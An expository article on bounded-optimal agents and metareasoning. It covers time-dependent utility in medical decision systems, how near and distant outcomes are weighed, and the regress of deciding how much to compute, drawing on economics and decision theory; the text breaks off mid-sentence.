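# Open problems for bounded-optimal agents: short-run against long-run utility, and the regress of reasoning about one's own reasoning

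## What a bounded-optimal agent is, and the two questions it leaves open

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited time, memory and computing speed. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program that recommends treatments. It is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as every other program its hardware could run. Eric Horvitz introduced the term in 1987, and Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined it mathematically in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

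The older term "bounded rationality" goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, it now covers many accounts of effective behaviour that depart from perfect rationality, some of them descriptions of what people do and others advice. Bounded optimality is narrower. It keeps the idea that a rational agent gets the best result available, but applies it to the choice of a program instead of an act.

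That leaves two questions, both of which Horvitz listed as open research problems in 1990. One is how an agent should weigh near outcomes against distant ones over its whole life. The other is how it can decide how much to think without first having to think about that decision, and so on without end.

### A patient who worsens while the machine computes

Suppose a patient in acute respiratory distress has either a life-threatening condition that calls for mechanical ventilation, which is itself dangerous, or a minor reaction that usually passes with little treatment. A computer is given his symptoms and must recommend whether to ventilate him. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, ran cases like this on a research system called Protos.

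The usual rule for such a choice is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the medical case the utility also depends on when the treatment starts. For an action A taken at time t, with possible conditions H and observed symptoms E,

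$$eu(A,t)=\sum_{H} p(H\mid E)\,u(A,H,t).$$

In an example with invented numbers, ventilating a patient has utility 0.9 if he has the severe condition and 0.7 if he has the minor reaction. Not ventilating him has utility 0.3 if he has the severe condition and 1 if he has the minor reaction. If the probability of the severe condition is 0.4, ventilating has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78 and not ventilating has 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72, so the machine should recommend ventilation. The two actions have equal expected utility when the probability is one third.

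Suppose for simplicity that one more minute of computing would settle the diagnosis for certain, and that a minute's delay cuts the value of ventilating a severely ill patient from 0.9 to 0.6. Computing first is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84, which is more than the 0.78 from acting at once, so the machine should keep computing. If the patient is failing faster and the value drops to 0.4 within the minute, computing first is worth only 0.76. The machine should then act at once on its rough guess, because the delay would harm the patient more than a certain diagnosis would help.

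Horvitz and Rutledge obtained real utilities by asking about gambles. A decision maker imagines a treatment that would instantly cure his illness but might, with probability p, kill him immediately and painlessly. He names the p at which this gamble seems as good to him as ordinary treatment at time t. If p is higher for a later t, the difference measures the loss in utility from the delay. They expressed this loss in micromorts, which are one-in-a-million chances of death.

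In the respiratory case, Protos computed for 20 seconds and then recommended against the invasive treatment. When Horvitz and Rutledge made the same case less urgent, it ran for 40 seconds, long enough to prove that further computing could not change the answer. In a cardiac case, the value of treating heart failure shrank with delay as e^(−0.001t), and Protos took 115 seconds. When they lowered the patient's blood pressure, Protos raised the rate of decay eightfold and stopped after 30 seconds. At that rate, waiting 115 seconds would have left about 40 per cent of the treatment's value. These were simplified problems, and Horvitz and Rutledge admitted that existing exact methods could solve them faster than Protos's approximation method could finish. The runs therefore illustrate the trade-off well but are weak evidence that a hospital would gain from the system.

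*Time-Critical Reasoning* distinguishes urgent situations, where the loss grows with every moment of delay, from deadlines, where delay causes little or no loss up to some point and a large loss after it.

The medical system does two kinds of computation. Calculating the probability of the severe condition is object-level reasoning, because it is about the patient. Estimating whether another second of that calculation is worth the delay is meta-level reasoning, or metareasoning, because it is about the first computation. Protos alternates between the two until it estimates that further object-level reasoning would bring no more benefit.

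### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards to which one might hold such a machine.

A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived so far. The medical system would have to recommend the best treatment the moment the symptoms came in. Computing takes time, so no real system can be perfectly rational outside trivial environments.

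Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually make the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. An agent that meets this standard might choose the right treatment only after the patient has died, and a chess program that meets it might take 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

For each decision, metalevel rationality requires the agent to find the best combination of computations to run and action to take afterward. Finding that combination also takes time and is often harder than the diagnosis.

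A bounded-optimal agent's program has the highest expected utility of all the programs its machine can run. This standard applies to how the program does across all the cases it will meet, not to any single diagnosis or computation.

Even if nobody can meet the first standard, it may still be useful as something to approximate. Philosophers have defended unreachable ideals this way, much as physicists begin with models that leave out friction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* sets that defence against an example from Christopher Cherniak. A person checking just 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would face about 1.4 tredecillion cases, a 43-digit number, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but the figure matches 2^140, the number of ways to mark 140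 beliefs true or false.) The example shows that the ideal is out of reach, which its defenders already grant. For design, the question is whether aiming at the ideal brings an agent closer to the best it can do. Russell and Subramanian suspect that it may not, and that designs built for calculative rationality may be poor starting points, but they call this belief unproven.

### The formula and its inputs

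Russell and Subramanian write the definition as

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),\qquad V(l,M,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}}p(E)\,U(h_{l,M,E}).$$

Here h is the history that results when program l runs on machine M in environment E. To find the bounded-optimal program, one would try every program that M can run in every environment and score each history with U. One would then average each program's scores, weighted by the probability of each environment, and choose the program with the highest average. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) gives essentially the same formula in its account of software that chooses and tunes learning algorithms.

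The definition of a bounded-optimal agent has three inputs. The speed and memory of the machine, M, determine which programs it can run and how much each can do before the world changes. The class of environments, with probabilities p(E), is the range of situations the agent may face. For the medical system, this is the mix of patients and how fast they decline. The designer's utility function, U, assigns a number to each history, and the program need not represent it.

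The definition has no separate penalty for time spent thinking because U already includes the effects of delay. While a program is still computing, the machine does nothing for the patient, the patient gets worse, and that decline is part of the history that U evaluates.

The main attraction of the definition is that some program always satisfies it. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equals, must be the best. This shows that a best program exists but not which one it is. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, which is 2 to the power of about 67 million. At least one of those plays the best tournament chess possible on that computer. Russell and Subramanian do not identify it, though they do prove which programs are best in much simpler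 settings, such as a mail-sorting machine.

A bounded-optimal program may also stop early, guess wrong and treat a particular patient badly, yet still be the best program to have installed. Russell goes further and holds that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that one can only ask which configuration does best on average. That does not follow from the formula, which only ranks programs. A person could accept the ranking and still think that some of the best program's actions were irrational.

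### Near and distant outcomes

The utility function has to rank whole histories, but the definition doesn't specify how. This matters little in a single emergency, because the question about the gamble already reduces the rest of the patient's life to one number. But a system that runs on a ward for years has a history with thousands of patients in it. *Bounded optimality*, a short note on Horvitz's website, describes the goal as the best expected utility over a sequence of challenges, for example over the agent's lifetime. Applying that goal still requires deciding how to combine the early and late parts of the lifetime.

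Suppose the machine can run either of two programs. Program A produces 10 units of utility a month. Program B spends much of its first year's computing time improving its models of disease, so it produces 4 units a month that year and 11 a month afterwards. Over five years A has the higher total, 600 against 576. The totals are equal after seven years, and after ten B leads by 1,236 to 1,200.

If the system has no fixed end date, both totals grow without limit, so they cannot show which program is better. One remedy is a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each month of delay. A scores higher with a monthly factor of 0.98, but B does with 0.99. Another remedy is to compare long-run monthly averages. B then wins, and its poor first year does not count at all, however many patients it harmed. The machine and the patients are the same in every case, so which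 program is bounded-optimal depends entirely on a choice about U that the theory takes as given.

In their proofs, Russell and Subramanian avoid the difficulty by working with separate episodes. Each episode ends with an action, after which the environment resets, and the utility of the whole history is the sum of the episodes' utilities. This suits letters passing through a sorting machine better than it suits a hospital ward, where a ventilator in use for one patient is not free for the next, and where what the system learns from one case may change how it handles later ones.

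### Reasoning about how to reason

The other difficulty arises because any resources an agent commits to metareasoning are no longer available for solving the problem, as *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) points out. While Protos estimates whether to keep computing, the patient gets worse. A further calculation could determine whether the estimate was worth the time it took, but that calculation would take time too.

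A model of rational decision that includes the agent's cognitive limits generates a series of higher-order decision problems, which Thorstad (2022) calls the regress problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. This is especially awkward for metalevel rationality, which requires the best deliberation on each occasion, because finding that deliberation is another task for the same limited agent.

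A designer can cut the series off. Protos makes one quick estimate per cycle and includes the estimate's own running time in the calculation, but doesn't check whether the estimate is worth making. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, had already said in a footnote that limits on metalevel effort would have to come from experience or rules of thumb, because otherwise there is "a problem with infinite analytical regress". Cutting the series off lets the system reach a decision and the patient get treated, but it doesn't explain why the cut-off should come at one place and not another.

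Bounded optimality seems to avoid the regress because it compares complete programs from the outside. A program with a crude stopping rule is better than one with a careful rule if its average utility is higher, and neither program has to work out whether its own rule is justified. But a designer with limited resources still has to find the best program among an enormous number of candidates, and that search is also a computation. Much of the dispute is about whether leaving the choice to a designer ends the regress or only moves it.

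### Two meanings of "myopic"

Writers on both questions use the word "myopic", but in different senses. It can describe a short-horizon preference, which gives all or most of the weight to near outcomes. It can also describe a one-step estimate of a computation's value, a shortcut that assumes the agent must act immediately after the next computation.

Protos has only the second kind of myopia. Its utilities come from gambles over a patient's whole future life, so an outcome decades away can affect what it recommends. But in each cycle it compares acting now only with computing for one more increment and then acting.

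The shortcut can fail even when the preferences are correct. In the invented case above, the probability of the severe condition is 0.4 and the break-even point is one third. Suppose the next step of computation will move the probability to 0.45 or 0.35, with equal chances. Ventilation remains the better choice either way, so the step cannot change the action, its estimated benefit is zero, and the machine stops. Two or three more steps might have taken the probability below one third and spared the patient a dangerous treatment. Horvitz and Rutledge also saw the opposite failure, in which the estimate can favour continuing for several steps in a row while expected utility keeps falling. They began to add estimates of the benefit of two or more steps together.

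Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the one-step assumption is untenable in general. They also built an Othello program on that assumption, and the program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method for looking ahead in games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Othello is won or lost at the end, so the program pursued a result many moves away using estimates that each looked one computation ahead. Conversely, an agent could care only about the next hour and still plan its computing for that hour a thousand steps in advance.

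## The cost of deciding in economic theory, 1950s to 1991

Economists met the regress when they began to account for the time and money that thinking takes. In their standard model, an agent always takes the best option open to him and works out which one is best at no cost. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a foundation of expected utility theory, saw that this leads to odd advice. If a person may bet on a remote digit of π, the theory requires him to bet on the right one, because the digit follows from mathematics he already accepts, even if calculating it would cost more than the prize. In 1954 Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, quotes this remark among the few early mentions of the problem. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide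 How to Decide How to*, begins with Savage's 1967 question of whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would entail a paradox.

### Settling for good enough

In a 1955 article, Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information, computing capacity and time to compare everything they might do, so they look for an acceptable option rather than the best one. He later called this satisficing. A satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets an aspiration level. The level drops if acceptable options turn out to be scarce and rises if they are plentiful.

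The agent still has to set the level somehow. Suppose a seller expects offers between 0 and 100 dollars, all equally likely, and spends 2 dollars finding each new buyer. If he holds an offer of r dollars, one more buyer will improve on it by an average of (100 − r)²/200 dollars. That equals the 2-dollar cost when r is 80, so his best policy is to accept the first offer of 80 or more, which leaves him 80 dollars on average after search costs. If he guesses and sets the level at 70, he averages 78.33 dollars. Guessing is better if the calculation would have cost him more than the 1.67-dollar difference, but he can only learn that figure by doing the calculation.

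Simon's seller escapes this regress because experience adjusts his aspiration level and he never calculates the best one. Simon (1976), in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, calls behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, but this leaves open which deliberation is appropriate. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, observes that Simon never discussed the regress and attributes this to his mainly descriptive interests. A psychologist can just report the stopping rule that people use, but an agent's designer has to choose one.

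### Adding the cost to the problem

The statistician I. J. Good called the ordinary maximising of expected utility type I rationality, and used type II rationality for still maximising expected utility but allowing for the cost of deliberation.

Good also proved a result that shows how much depends on that cost. A rational agent should never turn down free information, a principle that Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes as a piece of Bayesian lore. In the respiratory case of the previous section, with a 0.4 probability of the severe condition, acting at once was worth 0.78. A free and instant diagnosis would let the machine ventilate only the patients who need it, which is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96. For any set of actions a and any evidence e,

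$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)],$$

because an agent who has seen the evidence can always ignore it and do what he would have done anyway. If thinking worked like free evidence, an agent would have no reason to stop while further thought might still change his mind. On the standard view that Wheeler reports, apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, and once that cost is in the open the agent simply has to trade it against the quality of his choice.

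William Baumol and Richard Quandt gave economists a rule for that trade in 1964. In their terms, a decision is optimally imperfect when the marginal cost of more refined calculation equals the marginal gain expected from it. They said that one could easily formulate the conditions, though as Conlisk points out, they did not actually present a model. He supplies one. A firm has a free rule of thumb X₀, and some unknown decision X* would be perfect. Each unit of effort T costs C and moves the firm's actual decision X(T) closer to X*, with some random error. The firm chooses T to maximise

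$$\mathbb{E}\{\Pi[X(T)]\}-CT,$$

where Π is the payoff. If effort is free, the firm ends up at X*, and if effort is very expensive, it stays with the rule of thumb.

Suppose the rule of thumb loses 100 dollars compared with the perfect decision, each hour of analysis halves the remaining loss, and an hour costs 10 dollars. The total loss after T hours is 100 × 2^(−T) + 10T, which is smallest at about 2.8 hours. The firm then loses about 14 dollars through its imperfect decision and pays about 28 dollars for the analysis.

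However, it spends no effort working out the figure of 2.8 hours or learning that each hour halves the loss. Sidney Winter objected to this in 1975, because an optimisation that covers everything, including its own costs, sounded to him as if it "may involve the logical difficulties of self-reference". Conlisk describes the difficulty as a series of problems P, F(P), F²(P) and so on. P is the choice of X. F(P) adds the choice of how much effort to spend on X, and F²(P) adds the choice of how much effort to spend on choosing that effort. A firm that finds P too hard to solve has no obvious way of solving F(P), which is often harder.

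Conlisk nevertheless recommends that economists stop at F(P), because the later problems are too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour. He also considers a deeper defence, that a firm that keeps meeting similar problems might drift towards the right amount of effort by trial and error, without calculating it. This would require the problems to stay hard enough for deliberation to matter, yet be alike enough for the same effort to suit all of them, and the firm would have to converge. He calls these conditions delicate. Stopping at F(P) may therefore be only a convenience for the modeller, though he thinks it a large improvement on models that leave out deliberation cost.

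### When a regress does no harm

Conlisk saw no reason to expect the sequence P, F(P), F²(P) to converge in most cases. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser had tried in 1988 to determine when it does, and Mongin later gave a simplified version of their model.

Mongin first argues that an infinite regress is not always a fault. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. This causes no trouble, and equivalent definitions exist that do not mention infinity. Mongin therefore treats a regress of decisions as an infinite sequence, which is harmless if it becomes stationary, meaning that every level after some level n gives the same decision as level n, and vicious otherwise.

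In his model a firm decides how many workers to hire at each possible wage e. A level-1 rule r₁ assigns a decision to every wage, and the best such rule maximises profit U. Working with a rule also costs money, because the firm has to pay programmers. At level 2 the firm takes this into account and looks for the rule that maximises

$$U(e,r_1(e))-C_1(e,r_1).$$

The search at level 2 has its own cost, C₂, which the firm counts only at level 3. The same pattern continues at higher levels, and at every level the firm leaves out that level's own cost.

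Mongin then assumes that, other things equal, a rule costs more the more distinct decisions it contains. Suppose the firm should hire ten workers at a low wage and six at a high one. The rule "ten if low, six if high" contains two decisions. At the low wage, "always ten" gives the same answer at a lower cost, so level 2 recommends "always ten" at the low wage and "always six" at the high wage. But this recommendation also varies with the wage, so level 3 replaces it with a cheaper constant one, and the same happens at every later level. Under this assumption, the regress never converges unless the best decision is the same at every wage.

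The example is weaker than it looks. If all constant rules cost the same, the firm hires ten workers at the low wage at every level, so its actions settle at once even though its rules never converge. Mongin does allow that one could define convergence by the level-1 decisions or by utility, perhaps with different results. The cheap rule is also strange, because "always ten" saves money only for a firm that already knows ten is right, which is what the costly calculation was meant to find out.

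Mongin admits that his conclusion depends on his assumptions, particularly the assumption that the wage affects the costs at every level. He says that the regress would have a completely different character without it. He offers the model as an argument that optimising is sometimes irrational, and says that it is not an impossibility theorem.

A firm could also adopt a rule that stops the regress. It would optimise up to some level and, above that, always accept the choice made at the level below. Such a routine converges trivially. Protos, which makes a single quick estimate per cycle, is an example. Mongin classes these routines as boundedly rational, since they may be grossly inefficient and nothing in them shows that the firm chose the right level.

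Defenders of optimisation had told him that real people reason through only a few levels, so the infinite series is irrelevant. One of his replies is that each stage might take so little time that infinitely many could fit into a finite period. That cannot help a machine, because every stage takes at least one processor step. His better reply is that anyone who claims an agent really optimises must say what the costs are at the levels the agent never considers, or else has no grounds for the claim. The regress is then a problem for the theorist even if the agent never notices it.

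### Lipman's agent

Lipman also assigns the regress to the theorist and shows that the theorist can complete it. His paper, which circulated in a working version in 1989, starts from an agent who has two actions. Action 0 pays 100 dollars. Action 1 pays f(1) dollars, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not. The agent has the number and the definition, so in one sense he knows the function, but he doesn't know what action 1 pays because knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it.

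Lipman treats this as uncertainty about the state of the world. The agent gives some probability to both "prime" and "not prime", even though one is logically impossible. Lipman borrows the idea from philosophers, notably Jaakko Hintikka, who called such states impossible possible worlds. Computing means discovering that some states are inconsistent and discarding them.

The argument also depends on the premise that an agent takes whatever option he perceives to be best, even if his perceptions are completely wrong. If he takes a different option, Lipman can see no explanation except whim, which no theory could predict. A model of limited rationality should therefore describe the agent's perceptions correctly and then let him optimise.

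The levels come from trying to describe those perceptions in full. At level 0 the agent has a set of actions D₀, a set of states S₀ that covers what he is unsure of, and a utility function u₀ that records how good each action seems to him in each state. But he could also compute, so level 1 has a larger set of actions, D₁, which contains every procedure of the form "run this computation, look at the output, then either act or run another". D₁ includes the original actions as procedures that compute nothing.

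The agent may be unsure about these new options too. He may not know how long a test will take or whether his calculator can handle it. A second set of states, S₁, covers this uncertainty, and the utility function grows to match, with the cost of each computation included. His view of the original actions does not change. Since he could also find out about his calculator, level 2 adds the procedures for doing that, with a further set of states S₂ for what he does not know about them. In general,

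$$D_{n+1}=D(S_0\times S_1\times\cdots\times S_n),$$

where D(S) stands for all the procedures that an agent could use to reduce the uncertainty S. Lipman is looking for a point where this growth ends. At that point the states describe everything the agent is unsure of about his menu, and the menu contains every available way of finding out more.

### A case with two levels

If the agent thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the number is not prime, action 1 is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80 dollars to him, so at level 0 he takes the certain 100 dollars.

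At level 1 he can test the number on his calculator and then pick the better action. Before costs, this is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140 dollars. The test costs him 10 dollars in time if the calculator's routine is quick and 90 if it is slow. He gives each a probability of one half, so the expected cost is 50. Testing is therefore worth 90 after costs, so he still takes the 100.

At level 2 he can spend 5 dollars' worth of time on the calculator's manual, which says whether the routine is quick. If it is, he runs the test, and if not, he takes the 100. The whole problem then looks like this, with payoffs in dollars and inferior procedures left out:

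| Option | Not prime, quick (0.2) | Not prime, slow (0.2) | Prime, quick (0.3) | Prime, slow (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Take action 1 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Test, then choose | 190 | 110 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Read the manual, test if quick | 185 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 110 |

Reading the manual is now best. A modeller who stopped at level 1 would have wrongly predicted that the agent takes the money without thinking. The three levels have become one ordinary decision problem, with a list of options and a list of states. If the agent is certain that the manual will cost him 5 dollars, he has nothing further to find out, so no more options are added.

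### Past the finite levels

Lipman considers it far too strong to assume that the agent's uncertainty always runs out after finitely many levels. Without that assumption, merging the menus from levels 0, 1, 2 and so on into one is not enough, because the merged menu leaves out some procedures the agent could follow. One such procedure begins with a computation from level 1, continues with one that first appears at level 2, then one from level 3, and so on without end. It is missing because everything on the merged menu comes from some particular finite level.

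So the construction has to continue through the infinite ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Some later ordinals are limits like ω, meaning they have no immediate predecessor. Lipman defines a menu D_α and a combined state set S^α for every ordinal α, and at each limit he merges everything below it.

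He first requires that each computation draw on at most ξ of the state sets, where ξ is a fixed number that may be infinite. If any function from states to outputs counted as a computation, there would always be more procedures than states, and the states could never describe all the uncertainty about the procedures.

Whether the menu has stopped growing at a limit α depends on how hard α is to reach from below. The cofinality of α, written cf(α), is the length of the shortest rising sequence of smaller ordinals that gets all the way up to it. For ω the cofinality is ω, since 1, 2, 3 and so on will do. Lipman's first theorem is that

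$$D_\alpha=D(S^\alpha)\iff \mathrm{cf}(\alpha)>\max\{\xi,\#H_d\}\ \text{ for every } d\in D(S^\alpha),$$

where #H_d is the number of different histories, or records of computations and their outputs, that procedure d can generate. The reasoning is fairly simple. A procedure can use at most one computation for each of its histories, so it can reach into only so many levels. If α is too far up for that many steps to climb, every procedure must already have appeared at some level below α.

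His second theorem puts a ceiling on the number of histories. If L is the set of possible outputs, no procedure generates more than

$$\sum_{n<\omega}(\#L)^n$$

of them, whatever the level. Ordinals with cofinality above any given size exist, so at some α the menu stops growing. If outputs are finite strings of 0s and 1s, for instance, and each computation draws on at most countably many state sets, the first uncountable ordinal is high enough. From that level on, the agent faces a single problem with one menu, one set of states and one utility function, and he picks the option that seems best. In that sense, Lipman concludes, a modeller loses no generality by assuming that an agent with limited rationality chooses his decision procedure optimally.

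The larger infinities matter less for a real machine than for the general theorem. If there are finitely many possible outputs, every procedure has a maximum number of steps, and ξ is finite, then merging the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on is enough. Lipman accepts that a limit on steps is appropriate where the agent faces a deadline and each computation takes some minimum time. If one went further and, as bounded optimality does, admitted only the finitely many programs that a given machine can run, the menu would have to stop growing at a finite level.

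Lipman's series converges and Mongin's does not because they treat the cost of choosing differently. Mongin follows the recommended rule from level to level, and each new level adds the cost of the choice the firm made at the level before. In Lipman's construction, each procedure on the menu already includes its own costs, and choosing from the menu is free because the agent can always act on his first impression without computing anything. If that final choice had a cost, the regress would start again.

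### What a bounded agent could do with it

Lipman does not claim to have given the agent a method. He describes the infinite sequence as the modeller's search for the right model, and the agent never has to think through the sequence. He also calls the result nonconstructive, because it shows that a suitable menu, set of states and utility function exist but not how to build them.

Lipman also doesn't explain where the agent's perceptions come from. A complete theory would derive how a problem looks to the agent from the objective facts, and then derive what the agent does. Lipman covers only the second step. To show how difficult the first is, he gives the example of a table that lists 45,000 strategies in rows, where the second strategy is always better than the first. The agent will probably notice this and avoid the first strategy. If the second strategy is moved to row 20,000, the agent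 may well miss it, although only the order of the rows has changed.

In the two-level case, the figure of 110 dollars came from arithmetic that the agent might get wrong or never attempt. In Lipman's theory, reading the manual is optimal if it seems best to him. If manuals seem useless to him, taking the 100 dollars is optimal, although he gives up 10 dollars on average. This standard is much weaker than bounded optimality, which scores an agent's program by how well it actually performs. A medical system that wrongly rated all computation as a waste of time would meet Lipman's standard even if its patients received the wrong treatment.

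Conlisk cites Lipman's result but remains doubtful about the regress in general. Even where the series of problems converges, he says, the limit may not describe a real decision maker. He also reports the complaint that utility maximisation predicts very little until the economist adds strong assumptions about the utility function. The complaint is especially strong for an agent whose perceptions may be anything, since some set of perceptions will fit almost any behaviour. Lipman agrees that useful predictions need further assumptions but thinks they are worth making, and in 1990 he used the approach to explain why real contracts leave so much out.

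Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that even one level up, it can be hard for a machine to calculate which item on the menu is best, so the theorem may be hard to turn into a program this way. In their example, a newspaper has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much it will save for each hour of computing on each city's routes. With five hours, it does best to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. Dividing the time in problems of this kind is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

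They also consider an agent that must choose among several actions and can first spend steps evaluating each one. Choosing which evaluation to do first is NP-hard, even if each evaluation takes one step and can only reveal a value of −1, 0 or 1.

These results concern the hardest cases. The newspaper's problem becomes easy if every extra hour saves less than the one before, and their proof doesn't rule out quick methods when the numbers involved are small. The results don't contradict Lipman, because his agent needs only an opinion about what is best. But an agent that wants a well-founded opinion has to spend effort reaching one, and Lipman notes that even on the completed menu no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

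## Putting a price on computation, 1983 to 1991

Lipman's agent may hold any opinion about what a computation is worth to him, but a machine's builder has to give it a way to calculate that value. In the 1980s a few computer scientists tried to supply one. In 1983 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Vineet Singh asked when choosing between problem-solving methods saves a program more effort than the choice itself takes.

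Suppose a program has two methods. On half of its problems the first method takes 2 seconds and the second takes 10, and on the other half the times are reversed. If the program always uses the first method, it averages 6 seconds. Checking which method is faster would cut the solving time to 2 seconds, so the check saves time if it takes less than 4 seconds. But if the first method is faster on nine problems out of ten, always using it averages 2.8 seconds, and the check saves time only if it takes less than 0.8 seconds. The better the default method is, the quicker the check has to be, so deciding whether to check requires knowing how good the default is.

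*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces the idea of controlling reasoning with decision theory to I. J. Good, who applied it to game-playing search in 1968. Horvitz's group developed the approach for medical decisions, and Russell and Eric Wefald developed it for games.

### The worth of an answer and the cost of waiting

In 1987 Horvitz split the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is what the result is worth to the person who will use it, regardless of how the machine got it. The inference-related value is that of the process itself, which mainly reflects the loss from delay but can also reflect other things, such as a physician's difficulty in following the program's reasoning. He called the two combined the comprehensive value.

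In the simplest case, the comprehensive value is the object-related value u_o minus the inference-related cost u_i. Suppose the machine has result π after computing for time r, and would have result π′ after a longer time r′. The value of the extra computation is then

$$\mathrm{EVC}=[u_o(\pi')-u_o(\pi)]-[u_i(r')-u_i(r)].$$

The value of an unfinished result depends on its use. A librarian who wants the names of the most overdue borrowers can use a half-sorted file if the worst offenders are already at the top. So an algorithm that puts records in their final places one at a time may suit him better than one that sorts the whole file faster but gives no usable result until it finishes. Horvitz called algorithms of the first kind flexible, and other researchers call them anytime algorithms. They are especially useful when the time available isn't known in advance.

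Horvitz's standard example is a flexible method whose result is worth 1 − e^(−kr) after r seconds, where 1 is the value of a complete answer. It improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If each second of delay costs C, the net value is 1 − e^(−kr) − Cr. Baumol and Quandt's rule, that the marginal gain should equal the marginal cost, then gives

$$r^*=\frac{\ln(k/C)}{k},\qquad u_c^*=1-\frac{C}{k}\left[1+\ln\frac{k}{C}\right].$$

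As an illustration with invented numbers, let k be 0.5. If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.05, the machine should stop after 4.6 seconds, for a net value of 0.67. If each second reduces it by 0.2, the machine should stop after 1.8 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. At 0.5 or more per second, any computing lowers the net value, so the machine should act at once. In a slower case from Horvitz and Breese, with k at 0.1, doubling the loss per second from 0.04 to 0.08 cut the best computing time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23 and the net value from 0.23 to 0.02.

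Urgency can also change which method is best. Horvitz compared stochastic simulation, which estimates a probability by repeated random sampling, with a cruder method that leaves some of the dependencies out of the medical model. He assumed that the crude method improves faster at first but later falls behind. As an invented example, suppose that simulation follows the curve above and the crude method is worth 0.6 × (1 − e^(−3r)). If each second of delay subtracts 0.05, the highest net value is 0.67 for simulation and 0.52 for the crude method. If each second subtracts 0.2, the crude method is better, with 0.39 against 0.23 for simulation.

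Subtracting a fixed amount for every second is accurate only if delay does the same harm whatever the machine recommends. This condition fails in the respiratory case, where Horvitz and his colleagues assumed that delay lowers the value of ventilating a patient in respiratory failure but does no harm to a patient who doesn't need the ventilator. In the 1987 paper, Horvitz had instead multiplied the value of the answer by a factor that shrinks with time, and he noted that treating this factor as independent of the patient's condition was also a simplification.

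### When the machine cannot foresee the result

The formulas so far assume that the machine knows how good its result will be after any given time. Usually it has only probabilities, so it has to average over the results it might get. If v and v′ describe the quality of the result before and after the extra computation, Horvitz and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{EVC}(r')=\sum_{v'}u_c(v',r')\,p(v'\mid r')-u_c(v,r).$$

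The probabilities can come from running the method on many earlier problems, from theory, or from an engineer who knows how the method behaves.

In the respiratory case, the machine has to calculate the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts, and an exact calculation may take too long. Let φ be the probability it would arrive at if it could finish. Until then it is uncertain about φ, and if it has to act immediately it should use the average of the values φ might take. Finishing the calculation instantly would be worth

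$$\mathrm{EVPC}=\int p(\varphi)\,\max_D u_o[D(\varphi)]\,d\varphi-\max_D u_o[D(\bar\varphi)],$$

where D is a decision, D(φ) is that decision taken when the probability of failure is φ, and φ̄ is the average.

In the earlier ventilation example, the machine should ventilate if the probability of the severe condition is above one third. If φ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, its average is 0.4, so a machine that acts now ventilates, for an expected utility of 0.78. A machine that could finish the calculation would ventilate at 0.6, for an expected utility of 0.82, and withhold the ventilator at 0.2, for 0.86. These average 0.84, so finishing the calculation is worth 0.06. A certain diagnosis would be worth 0.18, but calculating from the present symptoms cannot produce one, because even when finished it yields only a probability.

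The figure of 0.06 is also the most that further calculation could gain. If the known loss from delay is greater than this, a machine can act at once without estimating how far a partial calculation would get. Protos had a quick preliminary test with a similar purpose, which could let it act on its current average belief and skip the full analysis of whether to continue.

### Charging for the metareasoning

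In 1990 Horvitz added the time that metareasoning takes to the formula. If it takes r^M seconds out of a total of r, then

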